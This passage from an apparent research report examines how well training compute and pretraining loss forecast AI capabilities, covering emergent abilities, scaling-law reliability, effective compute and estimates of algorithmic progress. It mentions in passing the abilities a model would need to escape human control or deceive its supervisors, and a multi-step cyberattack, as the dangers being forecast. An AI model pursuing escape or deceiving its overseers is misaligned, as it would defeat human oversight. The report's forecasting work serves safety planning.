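Even within one family of models, a small uncertainty in loss means a large uncertainty in compute. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats from its level at 10²⁷ FLOP takes 0.7 orders of magnitude more compute with the corrected constants for Hoffmann's formula, or 0.4 with the published ones. A developer who knew, to within 0.01 nats, the loss at which a dangerous ability appears would still be unsure of the compute needed by about half an order of magnitude in either direction.

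### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above chance. The table gives the compute at which six of these abilities appeared.

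| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after fine-tuning to write out the steps | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | LaMDA, 40 million parameters |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- to 5-digit numbers | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| MMLU exam questions | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs | 5.0 × 10²³ | Gopher, 280 billion |
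| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

Wei and colleagues stress that the thresholds for these abilities are not fixed. For example, a tiny LaMDA model that had learned to write out its working could add 8-digit numbers with about 3.5 orders of magnitude less compute than GPT-3 needed to add shorter ones.

The last row of the table shows that a model's failure on a test doesn't necessarily mean its general approach can't succeed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. PaLM later passed with the same general approach and about eight times as much compute.

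*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that most of the suddenness with which models seem to gain abilities comes from how researchers score answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it gets all L steps right with probability p^L.

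Suppose a task has 50 steps, and every tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of a mistake on each step. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| OOMs of compute added | Success on each step, p | Success on the whole task, p⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 95% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 28% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.375% | 73% |

Success on each step rises smoothly, by less each time. Success on the whole task is close to zero for the first two models, then climbs by at least 20 percentage points with every OOM after the third model. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would score zero about 60% of the time. Someone who had measured p in the first three models and noticed the halving could have predicted the other three results, even though the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly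 to anyone looking only at the scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Scores for completely correct answers jumped between model sizes, while the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models did better than chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two ways of scoring. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

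Schaeffer concluded from this, in comments to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that larger models perform better but that there is no evidence of the whole being "greater than the sum of its parts". This is only partly reassuring when measuring the distance to danger. If the task is a 50-step cyberattack, the jump in the last column of the table is real, since an attack that fails at step 30 may do little harm. The argument does give researchers a better way to predict such a jump, if they know which steps to measure.

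Some sudden changes persist under a different score. Wei and colleagues had already considered the choice of score as an explanation and found it incomplete. For six BIG-Bench tasks, they confirmed that loss on the right answer improved in small models while scores stayed flat, but this did not let them predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

Du and colleagues repeated their analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with two scores that change continuously: the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options. They still found a threshold near a loss of 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that apparent jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they used the Brier score.

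The two results are less contradictory than they look. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, and lower is better. A model that always favours the first option scores worse, so its score can improve if it stops doing so, even without getting better at identifying the right answer. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models above the threshold improved on this measure, but none did better than giving every option the same probability.

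Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that luck also partly explains some jumps. They trained hundreds of copies of small models to add long numbers. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that could handle numbers longer than any in training and one that mostly could not. The share of successful copies grew gradually with size, even where the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure based on loss.

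Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in language models. They reset the final layer of Qwen2.5 models and trained 80 copies further on text that was 10% MMLU questions. The copies with half a billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. All the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better. Much of the split came from learning to answer in the required format, so the split is not strong evidence about deeper abilities.

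If luck also matters at the largest scales, the danger point would be a range of compute over which the probability of danger rises, not a single amount. A company usually trains its largest model only once, and finding no dangerous ability in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would then not rule one out in a second run of the same size.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not others, because researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models. Nobody has shown which kind of jump to expect in the abilities a model would need to escape human control.

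### How often can researchers forecast scores from loss?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had forecast performance from loss. As loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

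The relationship between loss and test scores also depended on which text was used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. When they measured loss on C4 text, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner as loss fell. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to improve sooner. The test scores were the same in both comparisons. Models have lower loss on text that resembles their training data, so changing the text used to measure loss can shift one group's loss more than the other's.

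The 39% success rate for forecasts depends on the experiments used to measure it. On one commonsense test, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in another set of experiments. That second set showed no trend on a test of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods might overcome many of these difficulties. But anyone forecasting a dangerous ability would need to know in advance that it is predictable, and the usual way to find out is to watch it improve.

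One response is to predict a model's loss on the right answers to a particular task, then convert that loss into a score using results from smaller models. Nakamura and colleagues report that an earlier project using this method predicted the scores of mid-sized models to within two percentage points. The method depends on a fixed set of right answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) adds that loss on those answers may not track the performance people care about.

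Another option is to predict accuracy directly from training compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a study from Apple, found that the logarithm of a model's accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute, as long as the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. The 50-step example suggests why logarithms help. The logarithm for the whole task, ln(p⁵⁰), equals 50 × ln p, where ln p is the logarithm for one step. Going down the table, −ln(p⁵⁰) roughly halves with each row (11.2, 5.3, 2.6, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.3), which makes it easy to extrapolate.

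The success rate is hard to measure early enough. The first model in the table succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so researchers would have to run the task that many times to expect one success. That is feasible for sums but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast a model's scores. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network takes the model's scores during the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

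Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped logistic curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points, so the network's error was 44% lower. Hu and colleagues had even given the logistic method the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not know. The network also predicted well for models larger than any in its training data and for tasks outside that data.

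About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network with the history of scores as input. The losses on individual tokens contributed the remaining 10%, and adding average loss to the earlier scores did not help. The result therefore supports forecasting from past scores more than forecasting from loss.

The forecasts also cover only a short range of compute. Going from 20% of a training run to the end is a fivefold increase, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, whereas the example of a warning at 10²⁷ FLOP and danger at 10²⁹ requires a forecast across two orders of magnitude. The network also needs informative early scores, which it lacks if the model is still failing every attempt at a task, because those scores are all zero.

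### What an average can hide

Average loss can also conceal an ability because most tokens have nothing to do with it. Suppose that a skill affects one token in every 10,000, perhaps the tokens in security reports that a model can predict only by spotting the flaw in a program. If the model's loss on those tokens falls by 1 nat and nothing else changes, its average loss falls by

1 nat × 1/10,000 = 0.0001 nats

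Lowering the loss on a token by 1 nat multiplies the probability the model gives it by about 2.7. Suppose 1 in 10,000 tokens depends on a particular skill. If a model went from giving these tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 90%, which is nearly complete mastery, its loss on them would fall by 4.5 nats, but its average loss over all tokens would fall by only 0.00045 nats.

For a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, Hoffmann's formula predicts the same 0.0001-nat fall in loss from about 1% more compute. No developer would notice a fall this small among the other differences between two models. With the corrected constants, going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.021 nats, as much as 210 separate improvements of this size would. Nobody can tell from the average loss which skills improved, if any did.

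Experiments show that important abilities can depend on very few tokens. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small models on several interleaved number sequences, each with its own label. After seeing a label, a model had to resume the matching sequence. It needed the label to predict the first item, but it could predict each later item from the one before. The models learned to continue a sequence well before they learned to start the right one. The researchers found a similar gap in a translation task with saved copies of OLMo, an open language model. In both cases, a model could predict most of the tokens in a task well but still be unable to begin it.

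*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several statistical measures of a small model changed abruptly within the same short stretch of training, with no visible change in the loss curve.

The remedy is to measure loss only on the relevant tokens, where the improvement of 1 nat would be obvious. But this requires knowing in advance which skill to look for and having examples of it. Researchers can collect examples of software flaws, but it is much less clear what text would show whether a model could deceive the people supervising it.

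### Long agentic tasks

A model that escaped human control would have to act as an agent, using tools and making decisions over hundreds or thousands of steps. None of the studies above tested this. Most used short questions with fixed answers. Du and colleagues tested their models with prompts alone. Hu and colleagues considered only tasks where a model chooses among given answers, and they note that results may differ on tasks where the model writes its own answers.

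The argument about multiplying probabilities is the most likely to carry over, because long tasks contain many places to fail. Under its assumptions, longer tasks need much more compute. To complete half of all 50-step tasks, a model can make a mistake on 1.4% of steps. For 500-step tasks the limit is 0.14%. If each OOM of compute halves the error rate, as in the invented example, a tenfold increase in length costs another 3.3 OOMs. (Evaluators measure progress on task length directly, as time horizons.)

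But an agent can often notice and correct a mistake, which a model taking an ordinary test cannot. A model that succeeds on 90% of steps would complete only 0.5% of 50-step tasks. If it learned to catch and repair four out of five of its mistakes, its effective error rate would fall from 10% to 2%, and it would complete 36% of the tasks. In the invented example, getting the same improvement by making fewer mistakes would take 2.3 OOMs more compute. Learning to recover from errors could therefore matter more than a large fall in loss, yet it might affect so few tokens that the average loss would barely change.

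Mistakes can also be less independent than the formula assumes. If a model cannot get past one kind of security check, its success rate on tasks that include one will stay at zero until it learns to, however reliable it is on the other steps. A forecast for those tasks based on its average success per step would be far too optimistic.

Two-step forecasts are also harder to apply to long tasks, because these rarely have one right answer. Two agents may fix the same program in completely different ways, so a model's loss on a recording of one successful attempt may have little to do with whether it would succeed with a different approach.

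The assumption that equal loss means equal ability is even weaker for agents, because they go through extensive post-training, including reinforcement learning, and this doesn't change their recorded pretraining loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change performance substantially while pretraining compute stays the same.

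A direct test would compare models that have the same pretraining loss but different sizes and designs, giving them the same post-training and the same long tasks. Nakamura and colleagues came closest, but they used mathematics problems that take a few steps. In their experiments, models with equal loss still differed after reinforcement learning.

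## Effective compute: counting better algorithms and data as extra compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did in 2020, although Epoch AI estimates that they used about the same amount of training compute. The newer model benefited from five more years of work on network designs, training methods and data.

A compute gap measured in plain FLOP doesn't account for better algorithms and data, so forecasters often measure it in effective compute, which counts these improvements as extra compute.

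### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a newer training method over an older one is the compute the older method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the compute the newer one needs. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C), where the newer method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the older method with C FLOP. A "method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the network design, the training settings and the balance between model size and amount of training text.

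Effective compute is then

effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

If a new method has a gain of 4, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that uses it has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to the old method. The new method therefore adds 0.6 OOMs of effective compute.

The gain depends on how we measure performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared training recipes from different years using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. At the largest budget, a recipe called NeoX reached a lower loss on held-out text than the older GPT-2 recipe but did worse on a set of benchmarks. Its gain over GPT-2 was therefore above 1 on loss and below 1 on the benchmarks, though noise in the benchmark scores may explain some of the difference.

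The gain can also be undefined. If the old method's performance levels off below the new model's, no amount of compute would make it match the new model, so there is no ratio to calculate.

### When a single multiplier is enough

Forecasters usually quote the gain as one number, such as "3x more efficient". To see when that works, take two methods whose reducible losses both follow power laws:

old method: L − E = K₁ × C^(−p₁)

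new method: L − E = K₂ × C^(−p₂)

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

f(C) = (K₁/K₂)^(1/p₂) × C^(1 − p₁/p₂)

If the exponents p₁ and p₂ are equal, f does not depend on C, so one multiplier describes the improvement at every scale. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the new curve is then the old one shifted left by a fixed distance. If the new method has the larger exponent, its curve is steeper and the gain keeps growing with compute.

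Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to three kinds of network. One was a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Another was a Transformer without the main improvements made since 2017. The third was an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fits were

- modern Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- early Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
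- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The table puts these constants into the formula for f(C). They are rounded, so the gains are approximate.

| Older method's compute (FLOP) | Modern Transformer's gain over early Transformer | Modern Transformer's gain over LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.1 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.3 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.6 | 93 |
| 10²² | 2.0 | 340 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.4 | 1,230 |

The two Transformer curves are nearly parallel. The gain from one to the other only doubles over eight OOMs, so a forecaster could treat it as about 1.5x without much error. The gain over the LSTM nearly doubles with every OOM, so no single number describes it. A forecaster who measured it at 10¹⁶ FLOP and applied it at 10²⁴ would underestimate it by a factor of more than 170.

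### How fast have methods improved?

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It covers models from 2012 to 2023 and concludes that the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss fell by a factor of about three each year. It uses Hoffmann's formula, with each model's parameters and tokens multiplied by efficiency factors that grow exponentially with the year of release. The estimate includes improvements in data as well as algorithms. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

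That approach assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the result. Suppose the developers with the best methods use less text because they can outperform competitors without more. Models trained on little text will then do surprisingly well, so the fit will underestimate the benefit of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the best developers use more text, the error goes the other way. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in a case where the best developers used less text, and as 16.5% in a case where they used more.

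Some evidence suggests that the real error is of the first kind. The exponent for text is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 estimate. The estimated logarithmic rate of progress is a time trend divided by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. If the whole estimate shrank in proportion, 3x a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

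Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b is the quality of a model's methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, since each family used one training recipe. This avoids part of Whitfill's problem. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

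That figure depends heavily on a dozen Llama models. The estimate is 4x a year using k from Llama 2 alone and 20x using k from Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. If we follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9x. The calculation also assumes that k is constant, which makes the curves parallel. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they had too little data to test it.

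The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how fast the compute needed to match a level of performance falls once some model has reached that level. Across many levels and models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction was 16x a year and the weighted average was about 60x. After considering other evidence, the author expected 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

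One critic objected that the result was mainly due to a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If an inefficient model is the first to reach some capability level, the next ordinary model to reach it makes progress look much faster than it was. When the author repeated the analysis without those two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, so the critic withdrew the claim.

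The method is still very sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI notes that one performance level implies progress of 30,000x a year. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 gives an even more absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month later with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which works out to 5¹², or about 244 million x, a year.

In image recognition, the measured rate of progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a reduction of about 3x a year. The compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, a reduction of more than 200,000x a year.

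Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 was 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is a judgement based on the other estimates, and it includes post-training. The table also has a simpler figure from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | OOMs per year |
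|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute to match GPT-2's loss | 2.5x | 0.4 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute to reach a given loss, 2012–2023 | 3x | 0.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given capability, excluding distilled models | 6x | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training, including post-training | 10x | 1.0 |
| MIRI | Compute to match a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 1.2 to 1.8 |

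The compute used in the largest training runs grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Estimates of how much better methods add range from less than that to more than twice as much.

MIRI's figure, a catch-up rate, is the least relevant to the first crossing of the danger point. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can learn from models that already have the capability, and even train on their output, while the first developer to reach it has no such models. The figure is more relevant to how soon other developers could follow.

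### Gains that grow with scale

Even a moderate estimate of 10x a year implies that DeepSeek-V3 was nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are.

The 2024 estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

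Most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a gain of 1.44×, a newer activation function gave 1.17×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. Improvements also overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 would have given a combined gain of 3.55× if their separate gains had multiplied, but the measured gain was 1.33×. The total gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9×.

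Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the team took figures from other studies: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the gains the team measured itself gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Scale can account for most of the difference. The steeper curve suggests that replacing LSTMs with Transformers helps far more in a large run than in a small one. The same is true of switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's, for which the team's formula gives a gain of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18× at 10²⁴.

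For the compute budgets of 2023, which they put at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.5 |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.5 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This gap could come from data, tokenizers, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation.

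The figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by about five OOMs, since the largest models had 29 million parameters and, by the 6ND rule, took roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Over that range, a small error in a slope changes the result a lot. When the team made the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it. LSTMs might also scale better than the fit suggests, since researchers have put much less effort into tuning large ones.

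Other work also suggests that some algorithms help more at larger scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used published results to estimate that the Transformer's gain over its predecessors was 20- to 50-fold in runs of up to about 10²¹ FLOP. In the paper's own small experiments, changes meant for large models made performance worse, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale. It cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies the gain grew with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2-fold gain.

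If a gain grows with compute, efficiency can appear to improve every year without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much compute their developers use. These models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. But they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so using that baseline gives an equally correct rate of progress of zero.

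### Measuring progress every year

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this effect inflates estimates of progress, but thinks it is small in the figures that AI companies use internally. The distortion builds up as compute grows after a discovery, and compute grows little when a company compares each new method with the one it used a few months earlier. The paper is about whether automated research could speed up AI while compute stays roughly fixed.

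In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains its best model in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better one. There are two ways to calculate the gain from the new methods.

1. At the new scale, the company estimates how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.
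2. At the old scale, it trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then asks how much the 2025 methods would need to match that. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5.

The first calculation credits the new methods with some of the benefit of tripling the compute, but the difference is only 0.12 OOMs.

We can extend the example to see what happens as the comparison becomes outdated. Suppose the company keeps tripling its compute every year until 2030 but never improves its methods again. If the gain over the 2025 methods keeps growing by a third with each tripling, the gain changes as follows.

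| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over 2025 methods | Gain over previous year's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2027 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 | 1 |
| 2028 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 | 1 |
| 2029 | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 | 1 |
| 2030 | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 10.5 | 1 |

The comparison with 2025 shows methods improving by a third every year. The yearly comparison correctly shows one improvement followed by none.

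The two comparisons also give different estimates of the company's progress between the same two models. Multiplying the yearly gains gives a total gain of 3.3, so the 2030 model has 810 times the effective compute of the 2025 model, or 2.9 OOMs more. With the direct gain of 10.5, the 2030 model has about 2,560 times as much, or 3.4 OOMs more.

Davidson's reply depends on how companies measure progress. He says he is guessing about this, and he asks them to publish the data. His reply also does little to support public estimates that cover many years. The 22,000-fold figure spans more than a decade in which compute grew by several orders of magnitude, so old discoveries could easily look like new ones.

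### How much of the gain comes from data?

Another explanation for the large totals is that developers now train on better text. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data matters more than most new algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2, yet perform far better. Millidge thinks matching them with Llama 2's kind of data would take many more orders of magnitude of compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

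Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still outperform Qwen3 on untested knowledge, such as the content of obscure forum posts from 2008. The gain from synthetic data is therefore large for some abilities and perhaps negative for others. Whether it improves dangerous abilities depends on whether developers train for those abilities or similar ones.

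Millidge bases this view on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the improvement comes from. Patel and Han ran a similar experiment, combining training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and scoring the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes gave 3.7.

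Using both together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, combining improvements measured one at a time would exaggerate the total.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar view from a different direction. Apart from the Transformer itself and Hoffmann's correction, he thinks that better core algorithms have probably made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

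6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Only the first factor comes from a measured trend. The others are guesses that fit the total, and Byrnes says he is not an expert on training language models. But the breakdown shows how easily people can mistake a fall in cost for an improvement in algorithms.

Byrnes also warns against counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut utilisation from 60% of peak speed to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%, which the company might call a 1.5x efficiency gain. But an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a 60% utilisation rate has already included that gain, and would count it again by multiplying the estimate by 1.5. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief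 executive, put algorithmic progress at about 4x a year in 2025.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a related problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distillation can produce a close copy with much less compute, but it does not let a developer use another 10²⁵ FLOP to get a model equivalent to one trained with 33 times as much. Distillation also cannot explain all algorithmic progress, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found rapid progress.

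Gains from better data may not last as models grow. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so what they learn from matters a lot, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small scales, but not filtering at all worked best with enough compute. If so, the gain from filtering shrinks with compute, unlike the gain from the Transformer, which grows, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would overstate how much filtering contributes to the largest runs. Patel and Han did not test artificially generated data or text written by paid experts, which may work differently.

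Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both help explain the gains in AI models. In the year before Epoch's assessment, models kept improving without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms. Neither explanation clearly accounts for the full gain.

### What this does to a gap in OOMs

Forecasters often describe the distance ahead by comparing it with past progress. Suppose two forecasters agree that the danger point is as far beyond today's best model as that model is beyond the best one from three years ago, and that training compute grew by 2.1 OOMs over those three years. The first thinks methods improved by 3x a year, which adds 1.4 OOMs, and reports a gap of 3.5 OOMs of effective compute. The second thinks they improved by 10x a year, which adds 3.0 OOMs, and reports a gap of 5.1 OOMs.

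It is more misleading when the forecasters report the same number but mean different distances, because they appear to agree. If both report a gap of four OOMs, the first means a distance about 13% larger than those three years of progress, and the second means one about 22% smaller.

Changing the reference method has a similar effect, even if everyone agrees on the facts. When the old and new methods' scaling curves have different exponents, p₁ and p₂, a gap of D OOMs with the new method equals D × p₂/p₁ OOMs of effective compute relative to the old one. If a warning came at 10²⁷ FLOP and danger at 10²⁹, both with modern Transformers, and if Gundlach and colleagues' curves held that far, the gap would be 2.0 OOMs in modern-Transformer compute, 2.1 in early-Transformer compute and 2.8 in LSTM compute. Nobody would choose LSTMs as the reference today, but today's methods could be just as outdated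 by the time anyone reaches the danger point.

A gap in effective compute therefore needs a stated reference method and measure of performance, and it should be clear whether the gain includes better data, distillation and post-training. For example, "two OOMs of effective compute" could describe many different training runs, while "a hundred times more training compute, using the methods of December 2026" describes a definite one, even if nobody can afford it yet.

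## What training compute and pretraining loss miss after pretraining

A model's pretraining loss is measured at the end of pretraining, so nothing its developers do afterwards changes it. Suppose a company pretrains a model to a loss of 1.85 nats, then trains it further by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The company also lets the model write 50,000 tokens of working before an answer instead of 500, gives it a web browser and a computer to run programs on, and sets a thousand copies to work on one project. Each change can make the system much more capable, but the pretraining loss stays at 1.85 nats.

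Training compute captures a little more than pretraining loss does, because it includes reinforcement learning if post-training is counted. It doesn't increase when a model works longer, uses tools or runs as more copies, because these don't change the model's parameters.

### What reinforcement learning spends its compute on

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical setup for teaching a model to reason. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a grader marks each attempt 1 or 0. For mathematics, the grader can be a program that checks the final answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the average for that problem and less likely to produce those that scored below it. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each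 wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, even though generating the attempts used compute.

Generating the attempts therefore takes about 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about 6. Khatri's team gave these jobs to separate groups of chips. The FLOP count excludes the time chips spend waiting for each other, which one of the team's design choices cut substantially.

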